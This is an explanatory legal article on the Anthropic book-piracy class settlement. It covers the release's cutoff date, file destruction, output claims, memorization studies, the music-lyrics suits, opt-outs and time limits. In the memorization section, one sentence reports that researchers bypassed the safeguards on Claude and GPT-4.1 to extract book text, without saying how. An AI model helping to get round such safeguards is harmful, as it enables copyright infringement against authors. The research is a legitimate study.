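The two sides signed a binding term sheet on August 25 and told Alsup and the Ninth Circuit the next morning, according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* therefore gives August 25 as the date of the binding agreement, although the full agreement followed on September 5.

The parties did not explain in the agreement why they used the earlier date, but it makes sense. Class counsel could put a price on conduct they had investigated, but they could not know what Anthropic would do next. The company had produced 54,782 documents between July 17 and August 25 alone, and the exchange of evidence was due to close on August 29. If the release had run until final approval in July 2026, Anthropic could have copied listed books for almost eleven more months without risking a lawsuit from class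 members.

The settlement agreement and the court's rulings differ on whether the release includes August 25 itself. Paragraph 1.29 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* excludes conduct "after August 25, 2025", so the release covers a copy that Anthropic made that day. But in his preliminary approval opinion, Alsup described the excluded conduct as "on or after August 25, 2025", and Martínez-Olguín quoted his wording in the final approval order.

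The agreement's wording probably still applies. The part of the final order that grants the release relies on the agreement's definition, Martínez-Olguín quoted Alsup only to answer objections about AI output and future conduct, and neither judge mentioned changing the date. An owner could still argue that the judges moved the cutoff by a day, because a later order normally governs and the parties had agreed that the court could narrow the release. The difference matters only for things Anthropic did on that one day.

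### A release is not a license

The release ends claims over past conduct without giving permission for future conduct, as a license would. The parties wrote in paragraph 1.29 that it is not "in any respect, a license to torrent, scan, or train AI models", and they applied this to all copyrighted works, not just the listed books. Owners also keep every claim over future copying, distribution and derivative works (new works based on existing ones). Class counsel made the same point to authors in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025).

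The settlement gives Anthropic no license to copy books after the cutoff, but that copying is still legal if it is fair use, as it would have been without the settlement. Anthropic cannot treat the $1.5 billion as payment for it.

### Why each new copy matters

US law treats each infringing copy as a separate wrong. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that the three-year limit for filing a copyright lawsuit runs separately for each infringing act. If Anthropic copied a book in 2021 and again in 2026, the owner can still have a claim over the second copy after giving up the claim over the first.

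The dismissal of *Bartz* with prejudice does not bar claims over conduct after the cutoff. In *Lawlor v. National Screen Service*, a 1955 antitrust case, the plaintiffs had settled an earlier lawsuit, and the court had dismissed it with prejudice. The Supreme Court still let them sue over later conduct of the same kind, because the earlier judgment could not end claims that did not yet exist.

An owner who won a new lawsuit over later copying could also get new statutory damages, because the limit of one award per work applies to each lawsuit separately. Nothing in the agreement lets Anthropic subtract the settlement payment from that award.

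Most listed books should meet the registration requirement for statutory damages, but their owners would have to prove the dates, because Anthropic accepted them only for the settlement. The requirement could be harder to meet for books registered between the LibGen download in June 2021 and the agreed download date of August 10, 2022. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a continuing series of similar infringements begins with the first one. Anthropic could argue that its copying of such a book began before the owner registered it. The owner could answer that a new download or training run years later is not part of the same series.

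These four examples concern listed books whose owners stayed in the settlement.

| What Anthropic does after the cutoff | Does the release cover it? | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a book from a pirate library in 2026 | No | Whether the download is fair use |
| Trains a new model in 2026 on a scan of a purchased book | No | Whether the training is fair use |
| Keeps a pirated file that it downloaded in 2021 | Only up to the cutoff | Whether keeping a file infringes copyright |
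| Sells access to a model that it trained in 2024 | It covers the training but not the later sales | Whether the model contains a copy of the book |

### A new download in 2026

An owner's case is strongest here because downloading makes a new copy and the agreement rules out any license to torrent. If Anthropic's software also uploaded parts of the file to other people, the owner could add a distribution claim.

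Anthropic could still argue fair use, as Meta successfully did over its own pirated downloads in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But after Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have trouble persuading a jury that it reasonably believed a new download was lawful, so it could struggle to reduce the damages to the $200 minimum.

### A new model trained on scanned books

Suppose Anthropic bought and scanned a listed novel in 2024, then used the scan to train a new model in 2026. The release would cover the scanning but not the copies made for the new training run. If a training run began before the cutoff and continued after it, the release would cover only the copies made by August 25. A copyright owner would probably need Anthropic's internal records to determine which copies were made after that date.

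The agreement allows Anthropic to keep its scans, but that does not by itself permit training on them. To defend the training, the company would rely on Alsup's June 2025 fair use ruling, which does not bind other owners or other judges. Martínez-Olguín's 2026 order approved the settlement without making a new ruling on fair use, so it did not strengthen Anthropic's position.

The *Kadrey* decision, which Judge Vince Chhabria issued two days after Alsup's, helps both sides. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. He ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, largely because they had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing works. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren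 to write.

An owner suing over a 2026 model would therefore try to supply the evidence that Chhabria found missing, such as figures showing that AI-written books took sales from similar human-written ones. That argument would be central under Chhabria's reasoning but would count for little under Alsup's. Anthropic would have an advantage that Meta lacked, because it paid for the books it scanned. Under these two rulings, Anthropic would have the better case unless the owner had strong evidence of lost sales.

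Suing would also be expensive. Alsup declined to certify a class for the scanned books, as the law firm Benesch noted, so copyright owners would have to sue individually or persuade another court to allow a class action.

### A pirated file kept after the cutoff

The release does not protect Anthropic from claims over keeping LibGen files after the cutoff. The copyright owner would still have to show that keeping them was an infringement.

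It is uncertain whether keeping a copy after the cutoff is a new infringement. The Copyright Act gives owners control over copying, adaptation, distribution, public performance and public display, but does not mention possession. Anthropic could argue that it made the infringing copy in 2021 and that leaving the file untouched on a disk did not create another. The owner could reply that Judge Alsup treated the permanent library as a use in its own right. But he was deciding whether fair use excused the copies, not whether each day of storage is a new infringement.

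The owner would have a better claim if Anthropic had copied the file again. Moving it to a new server or backing it up creates another copy. Opening it might also count, because the Ninth Circuit held in *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* in 1993 that loading software into a computer's memory makes a copy. Using the file in a new training run would clearly involve copying.

A claim based only on storage would be especially weak for the first year after the cutoff. The settlement gave Anthropic until 30 days after final judgment to destroy the files, and the company had a legal duty to preserve evidence. A court would be reluctant to penalize Anthropic for keeping files it did not yet have to delete.

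### An older model still on sale

Anthropic can sell a model for months or years after training it. If it trained a model on a listed book in 2024, the release ends any claim over that training. The release also extends to products and services, so it probably ends claims over sales of the model up to the cutoff. It does not cover later sales, because it applies only to conduct up to that date.

The owner would still need to show that those sales infringed copyright. If the model contains a copy of the book, Anthropic might be reproducing the book whenever it copies the model to another server, and distributing it whenever it supplies the model to another company. If the model contains only what it learned from the book, selling access to the model copies nothing from the book, and the owner would have to base the claim on the model's output.

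Foreign courts have reached different results on whether a model can contain a copy. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. The technical evidence differed between the cases, and neither court applied US law. But together the rulings suggest that a copyright owner would need evidence that a model had memorized a particular book, which would be hard to get for most of the 482,460 works.

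Anthropic could also argue that a release for building a model would be worth little if the company could not go on selling the model. The settlement's wording gives this argument some support, because the sentence ruling out a license mentions torrenting, scanning, training and infringing outputs, but not the continued sale of an existing model. However, the parties also preserved all claims over future reproduction and distribution, which weakens the argument. The release would probably not stop a lawsuit over later sales, though the copyright owner could easily lose for lack of evidence that the model contained the book.

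### Destroying the pirated files

Under paragraph 2.2, Anthropic must destroy all the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies derived from them, including the cleaned and converted versions its engineers made for training. The duty also covers millions of works that are not on the Works List, whose owners receive no money.

Anthropic can keep its scans of print books and any copies that came from the scans. Its duty to destroy copies does not cover Books3 either. The Authors Guild therefore overstated the duty when it told authors that Anthropic must destroy "all copies in its possession". If an owner argued that a research model trained on pirated books is itself a copy that came from them, the argument would probably fail, because Martínez-Olguín treated a request to delete models as beyond the scope of the settlement.

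The deadline is 30 days after final judgment. Martínez-Olguín entered judgment on July 20, 2026, which made the deadline August 19. Her order expressly states that it is a final judgment, and the parties used a different term, the "Effective Date", where they wanted to wait for appeals. Both points would weaken any argument by Anthropic that a judgment is not final until all appeals have ended.

The exception for evidence could cause a much longer delay. Anthropic does not have to destroy anything that a court order or a legal preservation duty requires it to keep. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) interprets this as postponing destruction until those duties expire. A company facing a lawsuit must generally keep relevant evidence, and authors who opted out are already suing Anthropic.

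The agreement refers to Anthropic's "existing" preservation obligation, which could mean only the duties it had when the parties signed in September 2025. A court is unlikely to adopt that reading because it would force Anthropic to destroy evidence in later lawsuits. The files could therefore survive for years. The agreement sets no deadline for destroying preserved files, and it does not require Anthropic to keep them apart from its working systems or let an outside expert inspect them.

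Anthropic must certify in writing to class counsel when it has destroyed the files. Neither side appears to have announced a certification by early December 2026. In August, the National Law Review still described the destruction as something Anthropic had to do. This does not show that the company missed the deadline, because it does not have to publish the certificate or file it with the court, and a preservation duty may have postponed the destruction. But owners cannot tell from the public record whether the files still exist.

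### Why a judge rejected the Google Books settlement

A class settlement that covers future conduct is much harder to get approved, as authors and publishers learned when they sued Google. Google had scanned more than 12 million books without permission and showed short extracts in its search results. The proposed settlement would have paid at least $45 million for books already scanned, with up to $300 for each main work, according to Midpage's *Authors Guild v. Google Inc*. It would also have let Google keep scanning books and sell access to them, sharing the revenue with the copyright owners.

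In March 2011, Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc* because it "would simply go too far". The law professor James Grimmelmann explained in The Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) that Chin separated the settlement of Google's past conduct from the arrangement for its future business. Chin objected mainly to the business arrangement, because the lawsuit was about scanning books and showing extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books.

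CEPIC's *Key Points Judge Chin's Rejection Proposed Google Book Settlement* quotes Chin's objection that the settlement would release claims "well beyond those presented in the case". He also thought it would give Google an advantage over competitors that had not copied books without permission. Mondaq's *Court Rejects Google Books Settlement* quotes his conclusion that the forward-looking part "exceeds what the Court may permit under Rule 23".

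The Google settlement would have bound copyright owners who did nothing, including people who could not be found. Chin thought owners should not have to come forward to stop others from using their books. He suggested many of his concerns would disappear if the settlement included only owners who chose to join.

The *Bartz* settlement also binds owners who do nothing, but they give up only past claims. If it had included a license for future training, the owners of more than 30,000 unclaimed books could have licensed their work to Anthropic without knowing it. A judge would also have had to decide whether about $3,000 was a fair price for training models that did not yet exist. Because the release covers only past claims, Alsup could compare the payment with the statutory damages for conduct the lawyers had already investigated.

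The same problem would have affected the licensing system that some *Bartz* objectors wanted. A voluntary system might have been acceptable, but one that automatically included every class member would have been much more like the Google settlement. Class counsel pointed out that the release does not cover future claims, so owners can still negotiate licenses themselves.

The authors won no damages from Google after Chin rejected their settlement. The parties never agreed on a version he would approve, and in 2013 he ruled that Google's scanning and extracts were fair use. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015.

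## Can owners still sue over what the AI writes?

Owners can still sue over text that an AI model produces, because the settlement releases no claim over it. This is true even if the book is on the Works List and its owner has taken the money, and whether Claude produced the text before or after August 25, 2025. But an owner who sued would have to show that Claude reproduced protected parts of the book, and that Anthropic, rather than the person who typed the prompt, is liable.

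### The exclusion for output claims

Under paragraph 1.29 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*, "no claims based on the output of AI models are released", and the release is not a license to create infringing outputs. Judge Martínez-Olguín confirmed in the final approval order that the release "does not apply to any output claims". Ropes & Gray also concluded that owners can sue over outputs that infringe the listed books.

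Without this exclusion, Anthropic would have had a second defence, because a final judgment normally stops plaintiffs from suing again over related claims they could have raised the first time. Courts generally make an exception when the parties have agreed to preserve a claim, as they did here.

The parties could leave claims about output out of the settlement because the lawsuit was never about output. "This case concerned AI inputs, not AI outputs," Alsup wrote in his preliminary approval opinion. In his June 2025 fair use ruling, he relied on the authors' not having alleged any infringing outputs, and he compared Anthropic's filtering software to the limits Google placed on how much of a scanned book each person could see. His ruling that training was fair use therefore doesn't decide whether it would be fair use for Claude to give a user a chapter of someone's novel.

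The owner has to sue over the output itself. If Claude reproduces a chapter, that may be good evidence that Anthropic trained on the book, but it does not revive the released claim over past training.

The settlement doesn't protect Claude's users either. If a company publishes a long passage that Claude copied from a listed novel, the novel's owner can sue that company.

### What an owner would have to prove

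An owner must prove that they own a valid copyright, that the defendant copied the book, and that the copy is substantially similar to the book's protected expression. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge first compares the two texts objectively, ignoring facts, ideas and stock scenes. If enough similarity remains, a jury decides whether an ordinary reader would find the works substantially similar.

Actual copying matters because two people can write similar sentences independently. Owners usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work. An owner could not rely on the stipulation that Anthropic downloaded every listed book, because it applies only to the settlement. Anthropic also denies using those files in its commercial models. But several hundred matching words would make coincidence implausible, wherever Anthropic got the text.

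How close Claude's text comes to the book largely determines the strength of the claim.

Owners have the best case when the AI reproduces their **verbatim text**. No fixed number of words is safe to copy. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a magazine's use of about 300 words from Gerald Ford's roughly 200,000-word memoir manuscript was not fair use. The magazine had published some of the most important passages before the book came out. Anthropic could much more easily defend a short quotation from a published novel in answer to a student's question.

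**Close paraphrase** can also infringe, since copyright protects more than the exact words. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let authors pursue a claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs, including a summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He held that a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed so much of the plot, characters and setting. He did not decide whether the summary was fair use. A brief description of a book's subject would be far harder to challenge.

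**Imitation of style** generally isn't infringement. If a user asks for a thriller in the manner of Andrea Bartz, and Claude invents the plot and characters, Bartz has no claim over the output, however much it sounds like her. She might have one if Claude borrowed a distinctive character or closely followed one of her plots. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), Martínez-Olguín rejected the plaintiffs' broader argument that every ChatGPT answer infringed their books because the model had trained on them.

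Imitation may do many authors the most harm, but the settlement's exclusion of claims over AI output does little to help them. This is because the argument that AI books flood the market concerns training, and class members have released their claims over Anthropic's past training on listed books.

### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

Researchers have recovered almost all of one famous novel from a version of Claude, but the evidence suggests that models can reproduce very little of most books.

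In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested models that anyone can download. They measured how much of a book a model had memorized well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models. They measured the share of each book that the models reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

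| Model | Book | Share | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.4% | Cooper and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 42% | Cooper and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.13% | Cooper and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | Ahmed and colleagues |
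| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76.8% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 70.3% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.0% | Ahmed and colleagues |

The 42 percent for Llama measures what the model could reproduce in short pieces, so it isn't comparable to the percentages for the commercial models, which measure text written out in one go. The commercial results can't be used to rank those models either, because the researchers used different settings for each. They had to bypass the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those on Gemini or Grok.

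The Claude result gives some support to Liz Hyder's objection that one of Anthropic's models could output whole books. It does not show that Anthropic trained that model on pirated files, because copies of *Harry Potter* and quotations from it are widely available online. It also does not show that ordinary users receive whole novels.

*Sandman Slim* is probably closer to the typical listed book. Its author, Richard Kadrey, was the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the evidence was that Llama would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The Works List contains hundreds of thousands of titles that few people quote online, including many academic monographs. Their owners keep the same output claims as the owner of a bestseller, but most will probably find no long passages from their books in the AI's output to sue over.

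### Who is responsible when a user asks for the text?

Even if Claude has copied a passage word for word, Anthropic can argue that the user infringed. The main test of this argument has involved song lyrics. Three groups of music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in October 2023 over 499 songs. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that Claude gave verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics for every song when asked directly.

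Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary by a website that tracks AI copyright cases. The company does not argue that Claude should reproduce copyrighted text. The publishers' motion quotes Amodei's public remark that "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content".

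A defendant is liable for direct infringement only if it caused the copying itself, which courts call volitional conduct. A shop that owns a photocopier is generally not the direct infringer when a customer copies a book on it. The publishers answer that Anthropic selected the lyrics for its training data and built the system that reproduces them. They also argue that Claude sometimes produced lyrics for users who had not asked for them, and that treating those users as infringers would be unfair.

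The publishers have the better argument when the user did not ask for the text. The question is closer when someone requests a particular song, but the photocopier comparison still has a weakness, because a photocopier customer brings the book and Claude's user may supply only a title.

A copyright owner can also argue that Anthropic is liable for its users' infringement, either because it helped or encouraged them (contributory infringement) or because it profited from infringement it could have stopped (vicarious infringement). Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing the lyrics cases in San Jose, dismissed both claims in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown that any actual user infringed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She let amended versions proceed that October. For the vicarious claim, she found it plausible that Anthropic profited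 from requests for lyrics, according to the law firm's later note, also titled *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

The publishers then permanently dropped both claims in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). They also dropped a vicarious claim from a second lawsuit. Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, attributes the second dismissal to a 2026 Supreme Court case about when an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy. The publishers' output claim in the first case now depends on showing that Anthropic itself did the copying. If Lee decides that only users copy, Anthropic could defeat that claim even though the lyrics match.

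Anthropic also argues that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs. The publishers cite cases in which copying for a plaintiff's investigator counted as infringement. Anthropic can reply that owners who request their own work have not shown that anyone else received it, and an author who relies only on their own tests could face the same reply. Records of what other users received would be better evidence, but Anthropic holds them.

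### Is a memorized book an input or an output?

The release is hardest to apply when a model has memorized a book. Courts disagree over whether the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, hold a copy of the book, because they contain no readable pages but can sometimes be used to reproduce the text closely.

Alsup wrote that class members give up claims over copying "up to the point of any AI output". Under that wording, the release covers a memorized copy while it stays in the weights, at least up to the cutoff date. The agreement supports this reading because it releases past claims over training and the "production of AI models". If Claude writes out the memorized passage, the owner has a separate claim, which the settlement preserves.

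Anthropic should not be able to defeat a claim over output by arguing that the output only reveals a copy it has already paid for. Models reproduce long passages because they have memorized them, so if the release covered everything that came from memorization, the exclusion for output would protect almost nothing.

An owner might argue that a claim over the model's weights is "based on" output because Claude's answers prove what the weights contain. The agreement doesn't define "based on", but a court would probably look at which act the owner calls an infringement. If that act was storing the book in the model before the cutoff, the claim is released, even if the proof comes from output Claude produced later.

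Rulings on memorization mostly fit this division. In the OpenAI lyrics case, the Munich court treated the copies in the model and the copies in ChatGPT's answers as separate infringements. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers, because simple prompts were enough to produce them. Under the London ruling on Stable Diffusion, an owner would have no claim over the weights but could still sue over output.

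US judges have not settled whether an AI model can itself be an infringing copy or adaptation of the works it was trained on. In 2023, Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's Llama models as adaptations of the authors' books. In 2024, Judge William Orrick let the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* pursue a claim that an image model contained compressed copies of their work. The US Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that copying a model's weights could infringe if the model had memorized substantial protected expression. For listed books, this disagreement matters mainly for conduct after the cutoff.

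The release could also affect what an owner can win. The Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, so an owner who won a case over outputs might ask the court to have the model deleted. Anthropic would answer that deletion would punish it for training, when the owner had already released those claims. A court would be more likely to order better filters. Anthropic has already agreed to maintain filters for lyrics, under a stipulation that Judge Lee approved in January 2025.

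### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has yet decided whether Anthropic is liable for Claude's output. The three lyrics cases are all before Lee.

| Case | Works | Position on output |
|---|---|---|
| First publishers' case, filed October 2023 | 499 | Both sides have asked for summary judgment |
| Second publishers' case, filed January 2026 | About 21,000 | Lee dismissed claims but allowed the publishers to amend |
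| BMG's case, filed March 2026 | 493 | Anthropic has asked for partial dismissal, with a hearing set for February 24, 2027 |

The first case is the furthest along. Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026 but did not rule, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, told her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months. She asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics showed a threat to demand for their songs. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, she also suggested that lyrics mixing existing material might be fair use.

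She was less receptive to the company at a later hearing. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Those categories could decide the case, since exact lyrics, mixtures of old lyrics and entirely new songs raise different legal questions.

The Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers joined a proposed brief supporting the music publishers, according to the list of filings in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. A ruling by Lee would not bind other judges. The lyrics of a whole song fit in a single answer, but most books don't, so most authors would have to sue over passages.

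The newer cases show how much an output claim depends on examples of infringing output. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reported that Anthropic challenged the output claim in the second publishers' case because the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output". Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* later reported that Lee had dismissed claims against the company and Amodei. The output claim was probably among them, because it was one of the two Anthropic had asked her to dismiss. In BMG's case, Anthropic is challenging the output claim only for newer Claude models, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

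An author who finds Claude reproducing a book should therefore save the full exchange, with the date and the name of the model. The date also matters because copyright claims have a three-year limit. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, so its earliest outputs are already older than that. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have, so some older claims may still be allowed. The settlement preserves output claims but does not give owners extra time to bring them.

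## What can owners do if their book was left off the list or they opted out?

Owners whose books were left off the list and owners who opted out can still sue Anthropic over its past downloading, copying and training, but they get nothing from the Settlement Fund. For most unlisted books, a lawsuit would cost more than it could bring in, because the owners registered their copyrights late or never registered them. Owners who opted out can usually ask for statutory damages, and more than 100 of them have sued. Anthropic argues that they sued too late.

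### What owners of unlisted books keep

The owner of an unlisted book keeps every claim over it. Martínez-Olguín confirmed in the final approval order that this applies even if the book seems to meet all the requirements for the class. Alsup explained in the preliminary approval opinion that accepting payment for another title doesn't change this.

However, it matters why a book is missing from the list. SFWA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement*, a guide from an association of science fiction and fantasy writers, says that Anthropic may have tried and failed to download the book, or that the book may have reached the pirate library too late. In either case, the owner has no claim over that download. Owners of other unlisted books would have to prove that Anthropic downloaded them, probably from the company's own records.

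### What a claim over an unlisted book is worth

An owner generally has to register a US book before suing over it. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the owner can't sue until the Copyright Office acts on the application. Owners of most foreign books can sue without registering, so the Italian publishers who objected to the settlement could sue now.

An owner who registered a book late can sue but cannot get the most valuable remedies. Section 412 bars both statutory damages and awards of legal fees for late-registered books, including foreign ones. The owner can recover only the actual loss, plus any of Anthropic's profits that came from the infringement.

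The loss on one book is probably small, perhaps the price of a copy or a reasonable license fee. The publishers Cohen described expected to pay authors less than $100 a title for AI licenses. The filing fee alone for a federal lawsuit is about $400.

Anthropic's profits are much larger, but an owner would have to connect them to a particular book. In *Mackie v. Rieser* (2002), the Ninth Circuit refused to give an artist a share of the Seattle Symphony's revenue after the orchestra used his work in a brochure, because he couldn't show that the picture had led to any ticket sales. An owner would face the same difficulty with one book among millions, especially since Anthropic denies that the LibGen and PiLiMi files went into its commercial models.

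Owners can also bring a claim more cheaply before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office. Without proof of loss, it can award up to $7,500 for each work that was registered late, and up to $15,000 for all such works in one case. But a defendant can refuse to take part, and Anthropic would have good reason to refuse if thousands of other owners might file claims too.

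Some unlisted books support larger claims than others. For example, a book published in 2010 and registered in 2018 fails the settlement's five-year test, but its owner can still seek statutory damages because the registration came before Anthropic's downloads. The owner loses only the automatic presumption that the copyright is valid. The same remedies may be available for a book that was registered on time but has no ISBN or ASIN, or for one that class counsel left off the list by mistake. Owners of these books have the most reason to consult a lawyer.

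An author whose publisher promised to register the book but didn't may also have a claim against the publisher for breach of contract. The loss is easier to calculate, since the author would have received about $1,563 under an even split, but the author would still have to show that registration would have put the book on the list. The problem was common enough that the Authors Guild surveyed writers about it in *Survey Results Detail Publishers' Failure to Register Authors' Copyrights* (2026). In September, the Guild's *Author Organizations Urge Publishers to Relinquish Anthropic Settlement Claims* (2026) called on publishers to compensate authors for unregistered works.

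### Has the time to sue run out?

Copyright owners have three years to sue, but it is unclear when that period began. If it began with each download, many claims had already expired when the authors filed *Bartz* on August 19, 2024.

| Download | Three years ended | Time left when *Bartz* began |
|---|---|---|
| Books3, early 2021 | Early 2024 | None |
| LibGen, June 2021 | June 2024 | None |
| PiLiMi, July 2022 | July 2025 | About 11 months |

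Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually start the clock later, when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. Anthropic did not announce its downloads, but Alsup described them in a public ruling in June 2025. An owner who could not have known before then would have until June 2028. Anthropic could argue that the filing of *Bartz* should have alerted owners. If a court agreed, the deadline would move to August 2027. The Supreme Court could also reject this discovery rule. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), it assumed the rule was valid without deciding the point.

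Under *American Pipe v. Utah*, a 1974 Supreme Court case, a class action pauses the time limit on claims by everyone in the proposed class until the court excludes them. The pause cannot revive an expired claim, so it would not help owners sue over the Books3 or LibGen downloads if the three-year limit began with the copying.

The class action could have paused the deadline to sue for owners of books from PiLiMi, but probably not for long enough. Alsup excluded late-registered books in July 2025, and in September he limited the class to the Works List. The 11 months left to sue would have run out by about September 2026 at the latest, so an owner who sues now over an unlisted PiLiMi download also needs the discovery rule.

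Owners of unlisted books could try to bring a new class action, but the Supreme Court held in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018) that the pause applies to individual suits but not to later class actions. A new class would need a representative whose own claim was still in time without the pause.

Owners have a separate three-year period to sue over each later copy. If Anthropic copied an unlisted book into a training set in 2024, the owner can sue over that copy until at least 2027. But Anthropic has a stronger fair use defence for training than for downloading.

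### Lawsuits over unlisted works

The clearest examples come from music companies, whose songs have copyrights separate from those of the books that print them. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026) reports that Round Hill, an independent music publisher and label, sued in August. Round Hill alleges that the books Anthropic took from LibGen included hundreds containing its lyrics and compositions, and attached a sample list of 500 works. Some of those books could be on the Works List, but listing a songbook would not automatically release the claims of a company that owns only a song in it.

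The major music publishers' second lawsuit concerns printed music as well as AI output. They are seeking $3 billion over sheet music and songbooks, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. That total is about the statutory maximum for 20,000 songs. The publishers can still amend the claims that Judge Lee dismissed in November, Law360 reported.

### How opting out worked

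Owners could opt out one book at a time, so someone with five listed books could exclude one and claim payment for the other four. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* required each owner to sign and send a separate request that identified the book and described the owner's interest in it. The parties banned mass opt-outs, so a law firm could not exclude hundreds of clients with one letter.

The deadline to opt out was February 9, 2026. Owners who had opted out could ask to rejoin the settlement until March 9, according to its official website, *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The decision to rejoin was final.

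An opt-out removed the book for everyone who owned a share of it. If an author opted out a novel, the publisher could not collect its half, even if it had already filed a claim. JND had to tell the other known owners, but they could not block the opt-out, and only the person who requested it could reverse it. This gave each owner a way to pressure the others. Alsup therefore ordered class counsel to warn owners that they could not demand anything in exchange for reversing an opt-out, and that anyone who demanded payment would be reported to the court.

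The co-owner should also keep the right to sue, since the book is no longer in the settlement. The agreement exempts "any person who elects to request exclusion" from the judgment but does not mention a co-owner who made no request. Still, it would make little sense for a publisher to lose both its payment and its claim because someone else opted out.

By the deadline, owners had sent 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 books, or 0.37 percent of the Works List. Anthropic had the right to cancel the settlement if opt-outs covered more than a certain number of books, but the parties blacked out that number in the public copy of the agreement. Keeping such a number secret makes it harder for opponents to organize just enough opt-outs to threaten a deal. Anthropic did not cancel, which would have required it to first discuss changes with class counsel and attend mediation.

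Some of the opt-outs followed an advertising campaign by ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm. Writer Beware's *Predatory Opt-Outs* (2025) described the firm's social media ads urging authors to leave the settlement. The firm contrasted the $3,000 payment with the $150,000 maximum. According to a later Writer Beware post, it did not make clear enough that signing up authorized it to opt the author out. The firm had to change its advertising after the matter reached the court. It later advertised up to $750,000 a book, which assumes an author wins the maximum from each of five companies.

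### Why the court allowed two late opt-outs and refused the rest

Ten owners asked to opt out after the deadline. Martínez-Olguín could accept a late request only for "excusable neglect", meaning the owner had a good enough reason for the delay. She allowed two and refused eight.

One of the two was from Laura Esquivel, the Mexican author of *Like Water for Chocolate*. Esquivel learned of the settlement from a friend on February 10, the day after the deadline, and spoke to a lawyer two days later. She then had a stroke and could not send her request until March 30. Esquivel, who speaks Spanish, also said she could not understand the notice, which had no Spanish translation. Her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, said he never received a notice. He heard about the case from Esquivel and sent his request on February 16, a week late.

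Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, waited until June 30 to submit a request. JND had mailed three notices to the address on file for Passman with the California State Bar, and none came back. The last was stamped as received on May 13. Passman had also asked a publisher about the settlement in April. Martínez-Olguín concluded that Passman had no good excuse for the delay and that accepting a request so many months late would undermine the finality of the settlement.

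These results depend on more than the length of the delay, since Esquivel was seven weeks late. She and Castells acted within days of learning about the case, and illness accounts for the rest of her delay. Passman knew about the settlement for at least ten weeks before asking to leave. Passman also objected to the settlement in case that request failed, but the judge rejected the objection because it was also late.

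### Who has sued after opting out?

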